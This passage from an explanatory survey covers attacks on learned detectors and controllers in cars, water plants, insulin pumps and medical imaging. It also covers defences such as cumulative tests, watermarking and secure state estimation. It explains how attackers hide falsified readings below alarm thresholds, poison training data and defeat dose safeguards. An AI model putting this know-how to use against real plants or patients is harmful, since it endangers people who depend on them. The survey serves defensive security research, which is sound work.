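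chance of hiding a real sign = *p*₁ · *p*₂ · … · *p*ₘ,

chance of planting a false sign = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, hiding succeeds only 3% of the time because it must work in all five, while planting a false sign succeeds 97% of the time because it needs to work in only one. The usual measure, an average over all frames, would be 50% in both cases. When Wang and colleagues applied their formula to outdoor measurements of the three hiding attacks, in which the attacker had full knowledge of the network, success fell from 57% to 7%, from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. An attack from one of the same papers that plants a false stop sign reached 88%.

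The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a sticker that works at 20 m in a given light probably also works at 15 m. That would make hiding easier and planting harder than the formulas predict. Memory also can't explain every failed attack on the cars, because the one model without memory resisted all six stop-sign attacks, and the model that two attacks defeated has it. The simplest additional explanation is that stickers designed for one network often don't work on another.

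### What follows for cars on sale

No study in the table reached level 3 with a full-size vehicle.

| Study | Setting | Highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Recorded drives | 1 |
| Khan and Hasan | Recorded drives | 1 |
| *DepthVanish*, plain repeated pattern | Physical patch | None |
| *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* | Simulation and real stereo images | 2 |
| Bhupathiraju and colleagues | Commercial cameras, simulation, test facility | 2 |
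| Burbano and colleagues, driving | Street photographs, small robot | 2 |
| Burbano and colleagues, drone landing | Closed-loop simulation | 3 |
| *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* | Commercial car | 1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Four commercial car models | 1 |

The commercial tests are the best evidence about cars that people can buy, and they suggest that a sticker from a published paper will probably not hide a sign from a randomly chosen car. They also show that one popular model had a weakness that outsiders could find without access to its software. Wang and colleagues reported it to the manufacturer.

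They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car from five brands, one of which they didn't test. They ran each combination only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one case out of eight. The cars drove at 5 mph on an empty rooftop car park in bright sunshine.

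An attack succeeded in these tests if the sign was missing from the car's display. Nobody measured whether the car would have driven through a junction, and an attentive driver could still have seen the sign. The four cars were also tested only against attacks that hide signs, which are harder when a car remembers signs it has already detected. A test with false signs could have turned out very differently.

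## What has been shown in industrial plants and medical devices?

Unlike a car, a waterworks repeats the same few operations for years, so its flows, levels and pump states follow regular patterns. An anomaly detector can learn these patterns from recordings without anyone writing down the physics. In the best-known attack studies on plants, the detector is learned but the controller is a conventional program. The attacker causes harm by manipulating a pump, valve or reading, and uses the adversarial input to hide the manipulation from the detector.

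### How a learned detector rebuilds readings

Many of these detectors use an autoencoder, a neural network trained to copy its input through a bottleneck. The network compresses the plant's *n* readings into a smaller set of numbers and rebuilds all *n* readings from them. The bottleneck is too narrow to carry each reading separately, so the network has to rely on correlations. For example, an open valve and a running pump imply a certain flow. The detector then computes the reconstruction error

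*e* = (1/*n*) · Σ (*x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ)²,

where *x*ᵢ is a reading and *x̂*ᵢ its rebuilt value, and raises an alarm when *e* passes a threshold. The differences *x*ᵢ − *x̂*ᵢ play the part of residuals, although the expected value comes from the other sensors and not from an estimator's prediction. Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older method, does the same with a purely linear compression.

A made-up example shows what this means for an attacker. Several flow meters sit on one pipe and always agree, so the detector stores only their average and rebuilds every reading as that average. An attacker replays an old recording on a share *q* of the meters, and the old flow differs from the true one by *d*. The average moves by *qd*. The false readings now miss it by (1 − *q*)*d* and the true ones by *qd*, which gives

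*e* = *q*(1 − *q*)² *d*² + (1 − *q*) *q*² *d*² = *q*(1 − *q*) *d*².

The error is zero if the attacker replays readings from none or all of the meters, and largest if they replay half. It is 0.09*d*² at 10% of the meters, 0.25*d*² at 50%, and still 0.0475*d*² at 95%. An attacker who can reach most but not all of the meters may therefore set off the alarm by replaying readings to hide the attack.

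### The water testbeds

Most published results on learned detectors for plants are based on a few datasets. The best known comes from SWaT (Secure Water Treatment), a small working treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. According to *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2025), the plant treats five gallons of water a minute in six stages and has 51 sensors and actuators. Its operators ran it continuously for eleven days, normally for the first seven, and carried out 36 attacks during the last four. Some attacks were meant to overflow or drain a tank, and others to break pipes or stop the filtration. WADI, a related testbed for water distribution, has 123 sensors and actuators. A third dataset, Batadal, comes from a simulated water network.

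Good results on one testbed may not carry over even to a neighbouring testbed. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2025), a review of detection methods, reports that detectors perform systematically worse on WADI than on SWaT. SWaT's seven days of normal operation also include few of the seasonal changes, repairs and operator habits that a detector would encounter in a working plant.

A detector's reported accuracy also depends on how the study splits and scores the data. Mustafa and colleagues report 95% accuracy for a detector on SWaT's attack recordings, but 396,019 of the 449,919 samples are normal, so a detector that never raised an alarm would score 88%. They also made their training examples by altering samples from the recordings they used for testing. The 95% is therefore weak evidence of how well the detector would handle attacks it has never seen.

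### Hiding an attack from the detector

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2020) tested how well an attacker could conceal an attack already under way. It used recordings from BATADAL and WADI in which manipulation of the plant had left traces in the readings. The attacker altered readings to remove those traces.

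Unless the attacker could change at least 95% of the readings, replaying normal data caused more alarms than doing nothing. This is the same effect as in the flow-meter example, but across a whole plant.

Two better-informed attackers were more effective. One knew the detector and could check whether an altered reading would raise an alarm. The other didn't know the detector but had learned from recordings what normal readings look like together. On WADI, changing 4 of 82 readings cut the detector's recall, the share of attack samples it flags, from 0.68 to 0.12. The attack that needed no knowledge of the detector also worked on detectors with other network designs, and the team demonstrated the approach in real time on a real testbed. Erba's dissertation, *Security Aspects of Anomaly Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023), extends the evaluation to other types of detector, to SWaT,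 and to a countermeasure that combines several detectors.

Physical correlations constrain the attacker here, as they do with the motor's speed and torque readings. If a tank's level reading goes up, the flow meter readings and the pump state must still account for the water. But the detector checks only the relations it has learned, and flags only deviations that exceed its threshold. Replaying recorded readings takes no account of those relations, but an attacker can satisfy them by choosing a few values carefully.

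### Blind spots in a detector that performs well

Engineers often test detectors by corrupting readings at random, which can be misleading. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, used recordings from a hydraulic test rig with 17 sensor channels. Four learned models assessed the condition of the rig's cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. A PCA detector monitored the channels by checking eight combinations of values that barely vary in normal operation. It flagged 82.8% of random changes to a single channel, with a false-alarm rate of 3.18%.

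Chebolu and colleagues then assumed that an attacker can rescale and shift each of one to four channels. For every group of channels and every condition model, they calculated whether a small change could alter the model's output without changing any of the eight checked values, and in 64.7% of cases it could.

Much of this follows from how many numbers the attacker controls and how many combinations the detector checks. An attacker with four channels chooses eight numbers, so a detector that checks only four combinations leaves at least four of the attacker's eight degrees of freedom unchecked. With four or fewer checks, the blind share rose to at least 98.9%. When the detector checked all 85 of its input values, no exact blind spot remained. Two detectors based on neural networks had no exact blind spots either, but attacks designed with full knowledge of them still exposed 24 to 39 vulnerable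 combinations of channels and condition model in each training run.

The blind spots this calculation identifies hold only for very small changes, which may do no harm, so the team ran full attacks on 680 cases. In 94 of them, the condition model gave a falsely reassuring answer, such as reporting full efficiency for a degraded cooler, and the detector raised no alarm. Operators can use the calculation to decide which groups of sensors to check first. With ten checks, it found a median of four failures, compared with two for a ranking by how close each case already was to an alarm. A simpler ranking, by how strongly the readings affect the condition model, did about as well as the calculation.

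### A real plant at a low false-alarm rate

A detector's false-alarm rate has to be low, or operators may switch it off. *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (Blakely, 2026) compared 11 detectors at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. With a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 a day, that rate produces about three false alarms a day, compared with about 29 at a rate of 1%.

The detectors monitored the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulation of a chemical plant with 53 channels, and a real test loop at a research facility, which has 143 channels and uses liquid sodium to carry heat. Blakely added the same kinds of disturbance, scaled to each channel's range, to recordings from both. The table gives the share of disturbed samples that the best detector of each type flagged, for disturbances that were often far from normal but stayed within the permitted range.

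| Disturbance | Classical, simulator | Neural, simulator | Classical, real plant | Neural, real plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False oscillation in a flow | 100% | 34% | 6% | 1% |
| Small changes that mimic an operator | 100% | 1% | 100% | 12% |
| Control loop driven towards instability | 100% | 90% | 100% | 1% |
| Linked channels moved together | 100% | 41% | 100% | 2% |
| Gradual loss of sensor precision | 100% | 79% | 100% | 0% |
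| Slow drift with dropouts | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Replay of earlier readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The neural detectors lost almost all their detection on the real plant. The classical ones, which include PCA, held up except on the false oscillation. The comparison somewhat favours the classical detectors, because the table shows the best of four of them but the best of only two neural ones. It also can't show that simulation itself caused the difference, because the two processes differ in other ways too. Blakely also tested a simple alarm on each channel's permitted range on the real plant, and it caught nothing at this severity.

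No type of detector caught the replay, although the earlier study found that partial replay raises extra alarms. Two differences probably explain this. Blakely's plant ran in a steady state for nearly the whole recording, so an earlier hour looked much like the present one, and *d* in the flow-meter formula was close to zero. Blakely also inserted the replay into recordings of normal operation, with no physical attack for it to hide. In the earlier study, the manipulated water system really had changed, and the untouched sensors showed it. The lack of detections is therefore weak evidence about whether these detectors would miss a replay that covered up a real leak.

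The high scores need similarly careful interpretation. None of Blakely's disturbances was adaptive, and he inserted them into existing recordings, so no controller reacted to them.

Averages also hide specific weaknesses. One of the classical detectors scores how fast the readings change. A constant offset doesn't alter the differences between samples, so this detector did no better than chance at catching it. A frozen sensor even scored lower than a healthy one, whose readings always carry some noise. Detectors that compare levels caught the frozen sensor easily. This is a good reason to run detectors that measure different quantities, even if one of them has the best average.

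### Attacks in the training data

A learned detector learns normal behaviour from recordings, and an attacker or a careless data export can add attack samples to them. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) tested 11 detectors on SWaT after adding attack samples equal to 1% to 10% of the normal training data. In other tests, they added noise to normal samples. The table shows six of the detectors. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect detector.

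| Detector | F1, clean training data | Attacks missed, clean training data | Largest loss of F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 20% | 0.442 |
| Local outlier factor | 0.876 | 14% | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder for single samples | 0.867 | 20% | 0.302 |
| Support vector machine | 0.814 | 29% | 0.068 |
| PCA | 0.813 | 31% | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 42% | 0.000 |

The detectors that scored best with clean training data lost the most when attack samples were mixed into it. At 1% contamination, the sequence autoencoder's F1 fell from 0.881 to about 0.440. The local outlier factor compares each new sample with its nearest neighbours in the training data, so a few attack samples there can make the rest of the same attack look normal. PCA fits one overall pattern to all the data, so a small group of samples hardly changes it. The isolation forest lost nothing, but it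 missed 42% of attack samples even with clean training data.

The test probably overstates the danger for the sequence autoencoder. Ozbek and colleagues drew the added samples at random from the whole attack recording, including the half on which they later tested that detector. An attacker would not have samples from an attack that had not yet happened. On the other hand, they kept the data used to set the alarm thresholds clean, which a real plant with contaminated data may not be able to do. Adding noise to normal samples had little effect, but they tried only one noise level.

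Controllers designed from recorded data have the same weakness. *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design* (Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports numerical experiments in which an attacker who knows the true system falsifies the data without changing its anomaly score, and the resulting controller makes the plant unstable.

### The loop in an automated insulin system

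People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. An automated insulin system replaces part of that function with a closed loop. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates the insulin dose, and a pump delivers it. The controlled system, or plant, is the patient's glucose metabolism, and the controller must keep glucose from going too low or too high. Very low glucose can quickly cause unconsciousness. High glucose does most of its damage over longer periods, though a severe lack of insulin is also an emergency.

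As in a car, falsified readings make the controller respond wrongly. A falsely high glucose reading makes the algorithm deliver too much insulin, and a falsely low one makes it withhold insulin the patient needs.

Dose limits cap how much insulin the pump may deliver at once or over a period, regardless of the algorithm's output. They slow down an attack but can't prevent one, because they have to allow enough insulin for a large meal, and that amount is dangerous without the meal. Many systems also stop the pump when glucose is low or about to become low. This safeguard usually depends on the same sensor as the dosing algorithm, so a false reading can defeat both. An occasional finger-prick blood test gives an independent value, as the second position sensor did for the car, but only when the patient takes one. Patients may also notice symptoms, although not reliably, particularly while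 asleep.

Insulin dosing errors are hard to correct because injected insulin keeps working for hours and the pump cannot remove it. The sensor also registers changes late, because it measures glucose in the fluid between cells, which lags behind blood glucose by several minutes. By the time a monitor detects falling glucose, the excess insulin is already in the body, and the patient has to eat something sugary. A monitor therefore has to predict danger well ahead, when the evidence is still weak.

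Normal glucose behaviour is also difficult to define. Glucose rises after meals, which patients often don't announce to the system, and changes with exercise, illness, stress and sleep. The same amount of insulin has very different effects in different people, and in the same person on different days. Sensors add errors, which can change when the patient fits a new sensor. An unexplained rise may come from a snack, a blocked pump tube, a failing sensor or an attack. A detector trained on many patients has to allow for all their differences, while one trained on a single patient has little data.

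False alarms are also a bigger problem for a patient than in a control room. A sensor that reports every five minutes gives 288 readings a day, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would mean about three false alarms a day, some of them at night. A rate of 0.1% would mean about two a week, which patients might tolerate.

### Tests on patients' records and virtual patients

Attackers can in principle reach medical devices. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) cites a 2019 recall of insulin pumps over cybersecurity risks. Testing an attack on a person would be unethical, so researchers use old patient records or simulated patients.

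For *Personalized insulin dose manipulation attack and its detection*, Levy-Loboda, Sheetrit and colleagues (2022) collected pump and sensor logs from 47 people with type 1 diabetes, 34 of them children. They simulated attacks that changed the insulin doses, calculated how each patient's glucose would have responded, and trained detectors to distinguish the altered logs from the genuine ones. The detectors recognised overdoses considerably better than underdoses, and performed better on adults' data than on children's. The simulated attacks left the glucose readings accurate, so the detectors had more reliable information than they would have if the sensor had been falsified.

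*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021), by Xugui Zhou, Homa Alemzadeh and their co-authors, presents monitors that predict when a patient is heading for danger. The monitors use rules about unsafe situations, such as giving more insulin when glucose is low and falling, with thresholds fitted to each patient. In simulations of two insulin systems with faults and attacks on the controller, the monitors' F1 score was up to 1.4 times that of the alternatives, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed hazards. When they also corrected the dose, they prevented 54% of the hazards.

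*KnowSafe* (2023), from the same group, combines such rules with a learned forecast of the patient's glucose. It prevented 92.8% of hazards in simulated patients, compared with 50.9% for rules alone and 52.7% for a purely learned method. The group reports a low false-alarm rate and no missed hazards. It also tested the predictions, but not hazard prevention, on data from a clinical trial.

Attackers can also target a learned monitor. In the 2022 study, the group altered the inputs of such monitors with random noise and with small worst-case changes of the kind known from image classifiers. Training the monitors with knowledge of unsafe situations reduced the error from these changes by up to 54.2% on average. This test is the group's closest to a falsified glucose reading, but it measured changes in the monitor's output rather than effects on a patient, and the data again came from simulated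 insulin systems.

*GlucOS* (2024) instead assumes that the dosing algorithm may be malicious. It limits a learned algorithm's doses by comparing them with those of a simple, trusted model. In simulation, patients spent 86.84% of the time in the desired glucose range with the learned algorithm under this limit, and 82.48% with the simple model alone, so the limit did not cancel out the benefit of learning. When the algorithm was set to overdose three virtual patients, they still averaged more than 70% of the time in range. In a laboratory bench test with a real pump, a separate safeguard detected every manipulated command sent to the pump and raised no false alarms.

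Checking commands is easier than checking readings. The system can compare a command with the one it sent, and any difference shows tampering. It can't check glucose readings this way, because the sensor is its only source for the patient's glucose. If the readings are false, the trusted model uses them too, and its limit will permit a dose that suits the false readings rather than the patient. The result for the pump commands therefore can't be taken as a detection rate for falsified glucose readings.

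### Altered medical images

Attacks on medical images threaten a diagnosis rather than a control loop. In *CT-GAN* (2019), Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues used a neural network to add signs of lung cancer to CT scans or remove them. Three radiologists who didn't know about the tampering misjudged nearly all the altered scans, and they still misjudged most after being told about it.

A clinician who reviews a scan before treatment will thus not necessarily notice tampering, but does have time and other evidence. A suspected tumour normally leads to further scans or a tissue sample before surgery, which can expose a fake. Erasing a real tumour from a scan is more dangerous, because nobody has a reason to look again after a clear result. An insulin pump, by contrast, acts on each new reading within minutes, usually without anyone checking it first.

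## How well can such inputs be detected?

A detector that runs ten tests a second with a 1% false-alarm rate produces 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Nobody can investigate so many, so engineers raise the threshold. Limiting false alarms to one a day requires a rate of about one in 864,000 tests. For a single reading with Gaussian noise, this raises the threshold from 2.6 standard deviations to almost 4.9, so an attacker who stays just below it can distort the reading nearly twice as much.

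Even one false alarm a day is a burden, because attacks are rare. A plant attacked once in ten years would have about 3,650 false alarms for every real one, and its operators may have stopped checking alarms long before the attack.

The actual alarm rate can also differ from the calculated one, because threshold formulas usually assume that successive residuals are independent. *Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (2018) points out that residuals can be correlated without any attack, which changes how often alarms occur. Porter, Joshi and colleagues therefore set their thresholds in that paper from simulations and recorded runs.

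### Measuring what an undetected attacker can do

Many studies report the share of known attacks that a detector catches. For example, in *Extending XReason*, Jemaa, Rashid and Tahar (2025) altered records of network traffic until a classifier mislabelled them. Their detector recognised 1,731 of the 2,821 successful alterations, or 61%. They give no false-alarm rate and didn't test alterations designed to evade the detector, so the detection rate could be very different for another batch of attacks.

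Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, start from an attacker who knows the model of the plant, the test and the threshold, and who always stays below that threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition, so it can't show which detector is better. They measure two other quantities for each threshold *τ*:

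- the greatest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause in a chosen quantity, such as the level in a tank,
- the expected time between false alarms, estimated as the length of a test without attacks divided by the number of alarms in it.

Plotting the deviation an attacker can cause without being detected against the time between false alarms gives a curve for each detector. The better detector allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. The attack has to be recalculated for each threshold, since an attacker would adapt to it. Time between false alarms is also easier to interpret than a false-alarm rate per test, because one false alarm an hour means the same to an operator whether the detector tests once a second or once a minute.

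Experiments on a small water treatment plant show how much detection can depend on whether the attacker knows the detector. The researchers first falsified the readings of an acidity sensor and the commands to a pump, and tried several random attacks. A cumulative test based on a simple linear model caught them all. They then designed attacks with knowledge of the detector. Even when the test used a more detailed linear model, the attacker could push the water's pH below 5, where it damages membranes and pipes, in less than three minutes without an alarm. With the best nonlinear model this took more than five minutes, but no model prevented it given enough time.

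The measure also shows the effect of factors outside the detector, such as the choice of controller. In a simulated power grid, Urbina and colleagues compared two controllers under attacks on the actuators. One responded only to the present error in the grid's frequency, while the other also responded to the accumulated error. The second controller eventually brought the frequency back to normal despite the attack, but the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden deviation of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. Under attacks on the sensors, the choice of controller made no difference to the long-term harm.

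The curve may understate the largest deviation an attacker can cause, because the team calculated the most harmful change one step at a time, which doesn't always find the most harmful sequence. A designer also has to choose the right quantity to measure, because a detector that protects the tank level well may do little to limit changes in the water's acidity.

### Why a robust detector is hard to build

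Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting small worst-case changes to an image is closely linked to classifying the changed image correctly, although detection seems easier. In the paper, a detector is a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance *ε* on an image *x* if it labels *x* correctly and, for every altered image within *ε* of *x*, either gives the correct label or rejects the image.

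From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance *ε*/2. Suppose an attacker has moved *x* by at most *ε*/2, to *x̂*. The classifier then works as follows:

1. It runs the detector on *x̂*. If the detector gives a label, the classifier uses it.
2. If the detector rejects *x̂*, the classifier searches all images within *ε*/2 of *x̂* for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

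The search always succeeds, because *x* itself lies within *ε*/2 of *x̂* and the detector accepts it. Whatever image *x*′ the search finds, its distance from *x* is at most

*ε*/2 + *ε*/2 = *ε*.

At that distance the detector either gives the correct label or rejects, and it didn't reject *x*′, so its label is correct. The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves the converse, that a classifier robust at *ε*/2 yields a detector robust at *ε*.

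The classifier in the proof must search all nearby images, which is far too slow in practice, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that robust classifiers today seem to be limited more by a shortage of data than of computing power. Claims about a detector should therefore arouse suspicion if they imply a far better classifier than anyone has built.

He applied this check to 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than the best known. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on small colour photographs at a distance of 2.9. That implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half that distance, 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of the detector. Carlini and Wagner's *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) had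 earlier surveyed ten detection methods and found adversarial inputs much harder to detect than researchers had thought.

The theorem doesn't show that detection is impossible. Among defences that come with a proof, the best results for detection and classification matched almost exactly when the detector was tested at twice the classifier's distance. One detector had a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at a certain distance, and the best classifier had 39% at half that distance. A detector can therefore cover changes about twice as large, which is a modest advantage. The proof also requires a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, doesn't obey it, so the result doesn't directly apply to a sticker on a road. The theorem also assumes that the detector and classifier receive the same input, and an additional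 sensor can make both tasks easier.

### A car that left its lane at a 1% false-alarm rate

On a simulated electric car, ud din and colleagues tested five intrusion detectors against their attack learned from recordings. The attack falsified only the car's sideways position. The car strayed up to 2.51 m from its course and was more than 0.9 m off course for 3.37 seconds. The table gives the share of attack samples that each detector flagged at a 1% false-alarm rate and, for comparison, the share flagged when the team added random noise instead.

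| Detector | Channels watched | Random noise | This attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CANet | Falsified channel only | 92.8% | 0.1% |
| INDRA | Falsified channel only | 92.7% | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | Several | 93.4% | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | Several | 98.3% | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | Several | 97.8% | 27.9% |

The last two detectors had trained on labelled examples of this very attack and still missed about three quarters of its samples.

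The last three detectors could still catch an attack, although the paper counts all five as evaded. A detector doesn't need to flag every sample. Suppose a monitor raises the alarm when a detector has flagged at least ten of the last 100 samples. If samples were independent, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would cause a false alarm in about one in 13 million 100-sample windows, while a detector that flags 25% of attack samples would raise the alarm in more than 99.9% of windows during the attack.

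The samples are far from independent. The simulation advances in steps of a millisecond, so a gust or a bump affects many samples in a row and the false alarms come in clusters. The alarms may also come too late. According to ud din and colleagues, the detectors that compare channels respond to the drift that the attack causes in the untouched readings, so the car has to move before they have much to detect. The published rates don't show whether the first flagged samples came before or after the car left its corridor. If a detector tests every step, a false-alarm rate of 1% means ten false alarms a second. A usable setting would need a much lower rate and would flag fewer attack samples.

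Counting alarms can't help the first two detectors in the same way, because they flagged fewer samples under attack than the 1% expected in normal driving. But unusually small residuals can also indicate an attack. The chi-squared statistic averaged 3.01 in normal driving and 2.21 under attack. An average over 1,000 independent samples would normally vary by only about 0.08, so a test that also checks for residuals that are too small could well have detected the attack. An attacker who knew about this test would presumably have avoided such a low average.

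The team also ran the attack in real time on a test bench with a simulated truck. The truck's speed deviated by 7.7 km/h, while the detector's statistic exceeded its threshold in only 0.43% of samples.

### Accumulating evidence over time

A test of single samples allows an attacker the full threshold at every step. A cumulative test takes some of that away. Urbina and colleagues used a CUSUM of the form

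*C*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *C*ₖ + |*r*ₖ| − *b*),

where *b* is the fixed allowance, and the detector raises an alarm when *C* passes its threshold. An attacker can use up the threshold once. After that, the average size of the residual can't exceed *b*. For Gaussian noise, the average size of a normal residual is 0.8 standard deviations, so *b* has to be somewhat larger, perhaps one standard deviation. An attacker who could previously hold every residual near three standard deviations is then limited to about one.

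In Urbina and colleagues' tank experiment, the attacker made the level appear lower than it was, and the tank overflowed if the error reached 0.3 m. A test of single samples prevented this only at thresholds that caused a great many false alarms, while the cumulative test prevented it at a threshold that gave 170 minutes between false alarms. That figure is rough, because the eight-hour test without attacks can have contained only about three false alarms. But the cumulative test also did better on recordings from a large American water utility and in the power grid simulation. Most of the earlier studies that the team reviewed, however, had used single samples.

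A cumulative test such as CUSUM takes time to build up evidence, and with a large allowance it misses small shifts, as the drift example showed. It also can't detect an attack that leaves no trace in the residual. Porter and colleagues compared CUSUM with a chi-squared test on a Segway robot that followed a path down a 16 m hallway. When they added random noise and set the false-alarm rate to 5%, CUSUM raised an alarm at 98% to 99% of time steps and the chi-squared test at 69%. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the gap was smaller, with CUSUM at 51% to 58% and the chi-squared test at 47%.

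The other attack replaced the readings with those of a fictitious robot that was following its path normally. The chi-squared test raised an alarm at 3% of steps, below the 5% false-alarm rate it was set to, and CUSUM's alarm rate rounded to zero at every setting. Accumulating residuals for longer can't help when they have the same distribution under attack as in normal operation.

### Comparing channels

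When two readings depend on the same physical process, each can be used to check the other. Urbina and colleagues searched the recordings from the water utility for signals that move together and found 4,310 strongly related pairs. One of the closest pairs had a correlation of 0.9996, so predicting one signal from the other leaves only √(1 − 0.9996²), or about 3%, of the predicted signal's usual spread unexplained. An attacker who falsifies one of the two has to keep it close to what the other predicts to avoid detection. A model that used both signals reduced the deviation an undetected attacker could cause, with either kind of test.

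Comparing related sensor readings costs little if the sensors already exist, but someone has to maintain the model of how the readings relate. A repaired valve or a new pump can change the relation between two flows, and the detector raises false alarms until engineers update the model. Relations found in recorded data can also be coincidental. For example, two tanks may fill at the same hours only because people use water at those hours.

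A high correlation between two signals does not show whether an attacker can reach both. If two flow meters report through the same industrial controller, whoever takes over that controller can falsify them together. A less closely correlated sensor with its own wiring may therefore give better protection. Ud din and colleagues similarly argue from their results that placing sensors and dividing them among channels are security decisions. A fair test of this defence has to include attackers who control whole groups of sensors that share equipment.

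### A secret signal in the commands

Physical watermarking can reveal when recorded or simulated sensor readings have replaced real ones. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Real readings show the plant's response to that signal, while a recording or simulation made without it does not.

*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the idea with a plant that has a single reading. With the secret signal *e*ₖ written separately, the reading develops as

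*y*ₖ₊₁ = *a* · *y*ₖ + *b* · (*u*ₖ + *e*ₖ) + *w*ₖ,

where *a* and *b* are now known constants of the plant. The estimator knows *e*ₖ and includes its effect in the prediction. If the reading is honest, only the noise *w*ₖ remains in the residual, and it has nothing to do with *e*ₖ. If the reading comes from a fictitious plant, the predicted response is missing from it, and the residual contains −*b* · *e*ₖ. The detector therefore checks two things over many samples: whether the residuals vary as much as usual, and whether they are uncorrelated with the earlier watermark.

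A weak watermark takes a long time to expose a false plant. If *b* · *e*ₖ has a fraction *q* of the residual's usual standard deviation, the correlation stands out by three standard deviations after roughly 9/*q*² samples. At *q* = 0.1 that is 900 samples, or 90 seconds at ten samples a second. Exposing a false plant within 36 seconds, the time one of the attacks in the drift example needed, would require a *q* of about 0.16.

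A stronger watermark disturbs the plant more. In tests by Porter and colleagues, the watermark raised their robot's average position error from 2.6 cm to 5.1 cm. They considered this harmless for the task and reported that the watermark detector consistently caught attacks that the other detectors missed. But the robot moved at only 0.6 m/s, and constant small changes in steering or dosing may be less acceptable in a fast car or an insulin pump.

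According to *Detecting Deception Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles via Linear Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2020), the mathematical guarantee holds only for tests over infinite time, and practical detectors use statistical versions over a limited period. This matters when an attacker passes on the true reading with a small offset. The correlation test misses the attack because the reading still contains the plant's response to the watermark. The other test does detect a constant offset, but slowly. In the drift example, a residual shift of 0.025 m raises the average squared residual by 1.6%. That increase would take about 74,000 samples, or two hours, to stand out by three standard deviations, but the car had left its lane after 36 seconds.

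*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (2017) shows that watermarking is also less accurate if its model leaves out persistent disturbances, which for a car could include a steady crosswind. The watermark also has to stay secret. An attacker who can read the commands sent to the actuators, as in Teixeira and colleagues' covert attack, can feed the same commands to a simulated plant, whose readings then contain the expected response. Tests that use only replayed recordings don't cover this attack.

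### Estimating the state despite false sensors

Some estimators are designed to find the true state despite false readings, rather than to raise an alarm. If three sensors measure the same position and one is far off, taking the median discards it. Suppose a plant has *p* sensors and an attacker controls at most *s* of them. *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks* (2020) states that an estimator can recover the state of a linear plant if and only if the remaining sensors still determine the state after any 2*s* are removed. This requires *s* to be less than *p*/2.

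The number is 2*s* rather than *s* because the defender doesn't know which sensors are false. Suppose two different states would produce the same readings on all but 2*s* sensors. If the plant is in the first state, the attacker can make *s* of those sensors read as they would in the second. If it is in the second state, the attacker can make the other *s* read as they would in the first. The readings are the same in both cases, so the defender can't tell the states apart. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) derives the condition from coding theory, in which a code that detects false readings on up to 2*s* sensors can correct them on *s*. The same halving appears in Tramèr's proof.

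A system with five identical position sensors can tolerate false readings from two of them. When sensors measure different things, their total number doesn't determine how many false ones the system can tolerate. A car with two position sensors and two speed sensors can't tolerate even one false reading, because without the two position sensors, the speed readings don't reveal where the car is.

Even a successful defence leaves some error because sensors are noisy. Suppose a car's controller uses the median of three position sensors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. If an attacker sends one reading far to the right, the median is whichever of the two unaltered readings is further right, which on average lies 0.11 m to the right of the true position. The controller therefore holds the car about 11 cm too far to the left. That may be acceptable in a wide lane, and the error doesn't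 keep growing.

*Attack-Resilient H2, H-infinity, and L1 State Estimator* (2018) shows that a weaker condition is enough to keep the estimation error bounded. When twice as many sensors as were attacked are removed, the rest need only reveal movements that don't die out by themselves. A heated tank, where most disturbances fade, therefore needs fewer sensors than a car.

A simple method checks every possible set of attacked sensors, which can take a lot of computation. If 5 of 20 sensors are attacked, there are 15,504 possible sets, and if 10 of 40 are attacked, there are about 848 million. In *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks*, Showkatbakhsh, Shoukry and colleagues (2019) use a logic solver to avoid checking every set, and also allow for false commands to the actuators.

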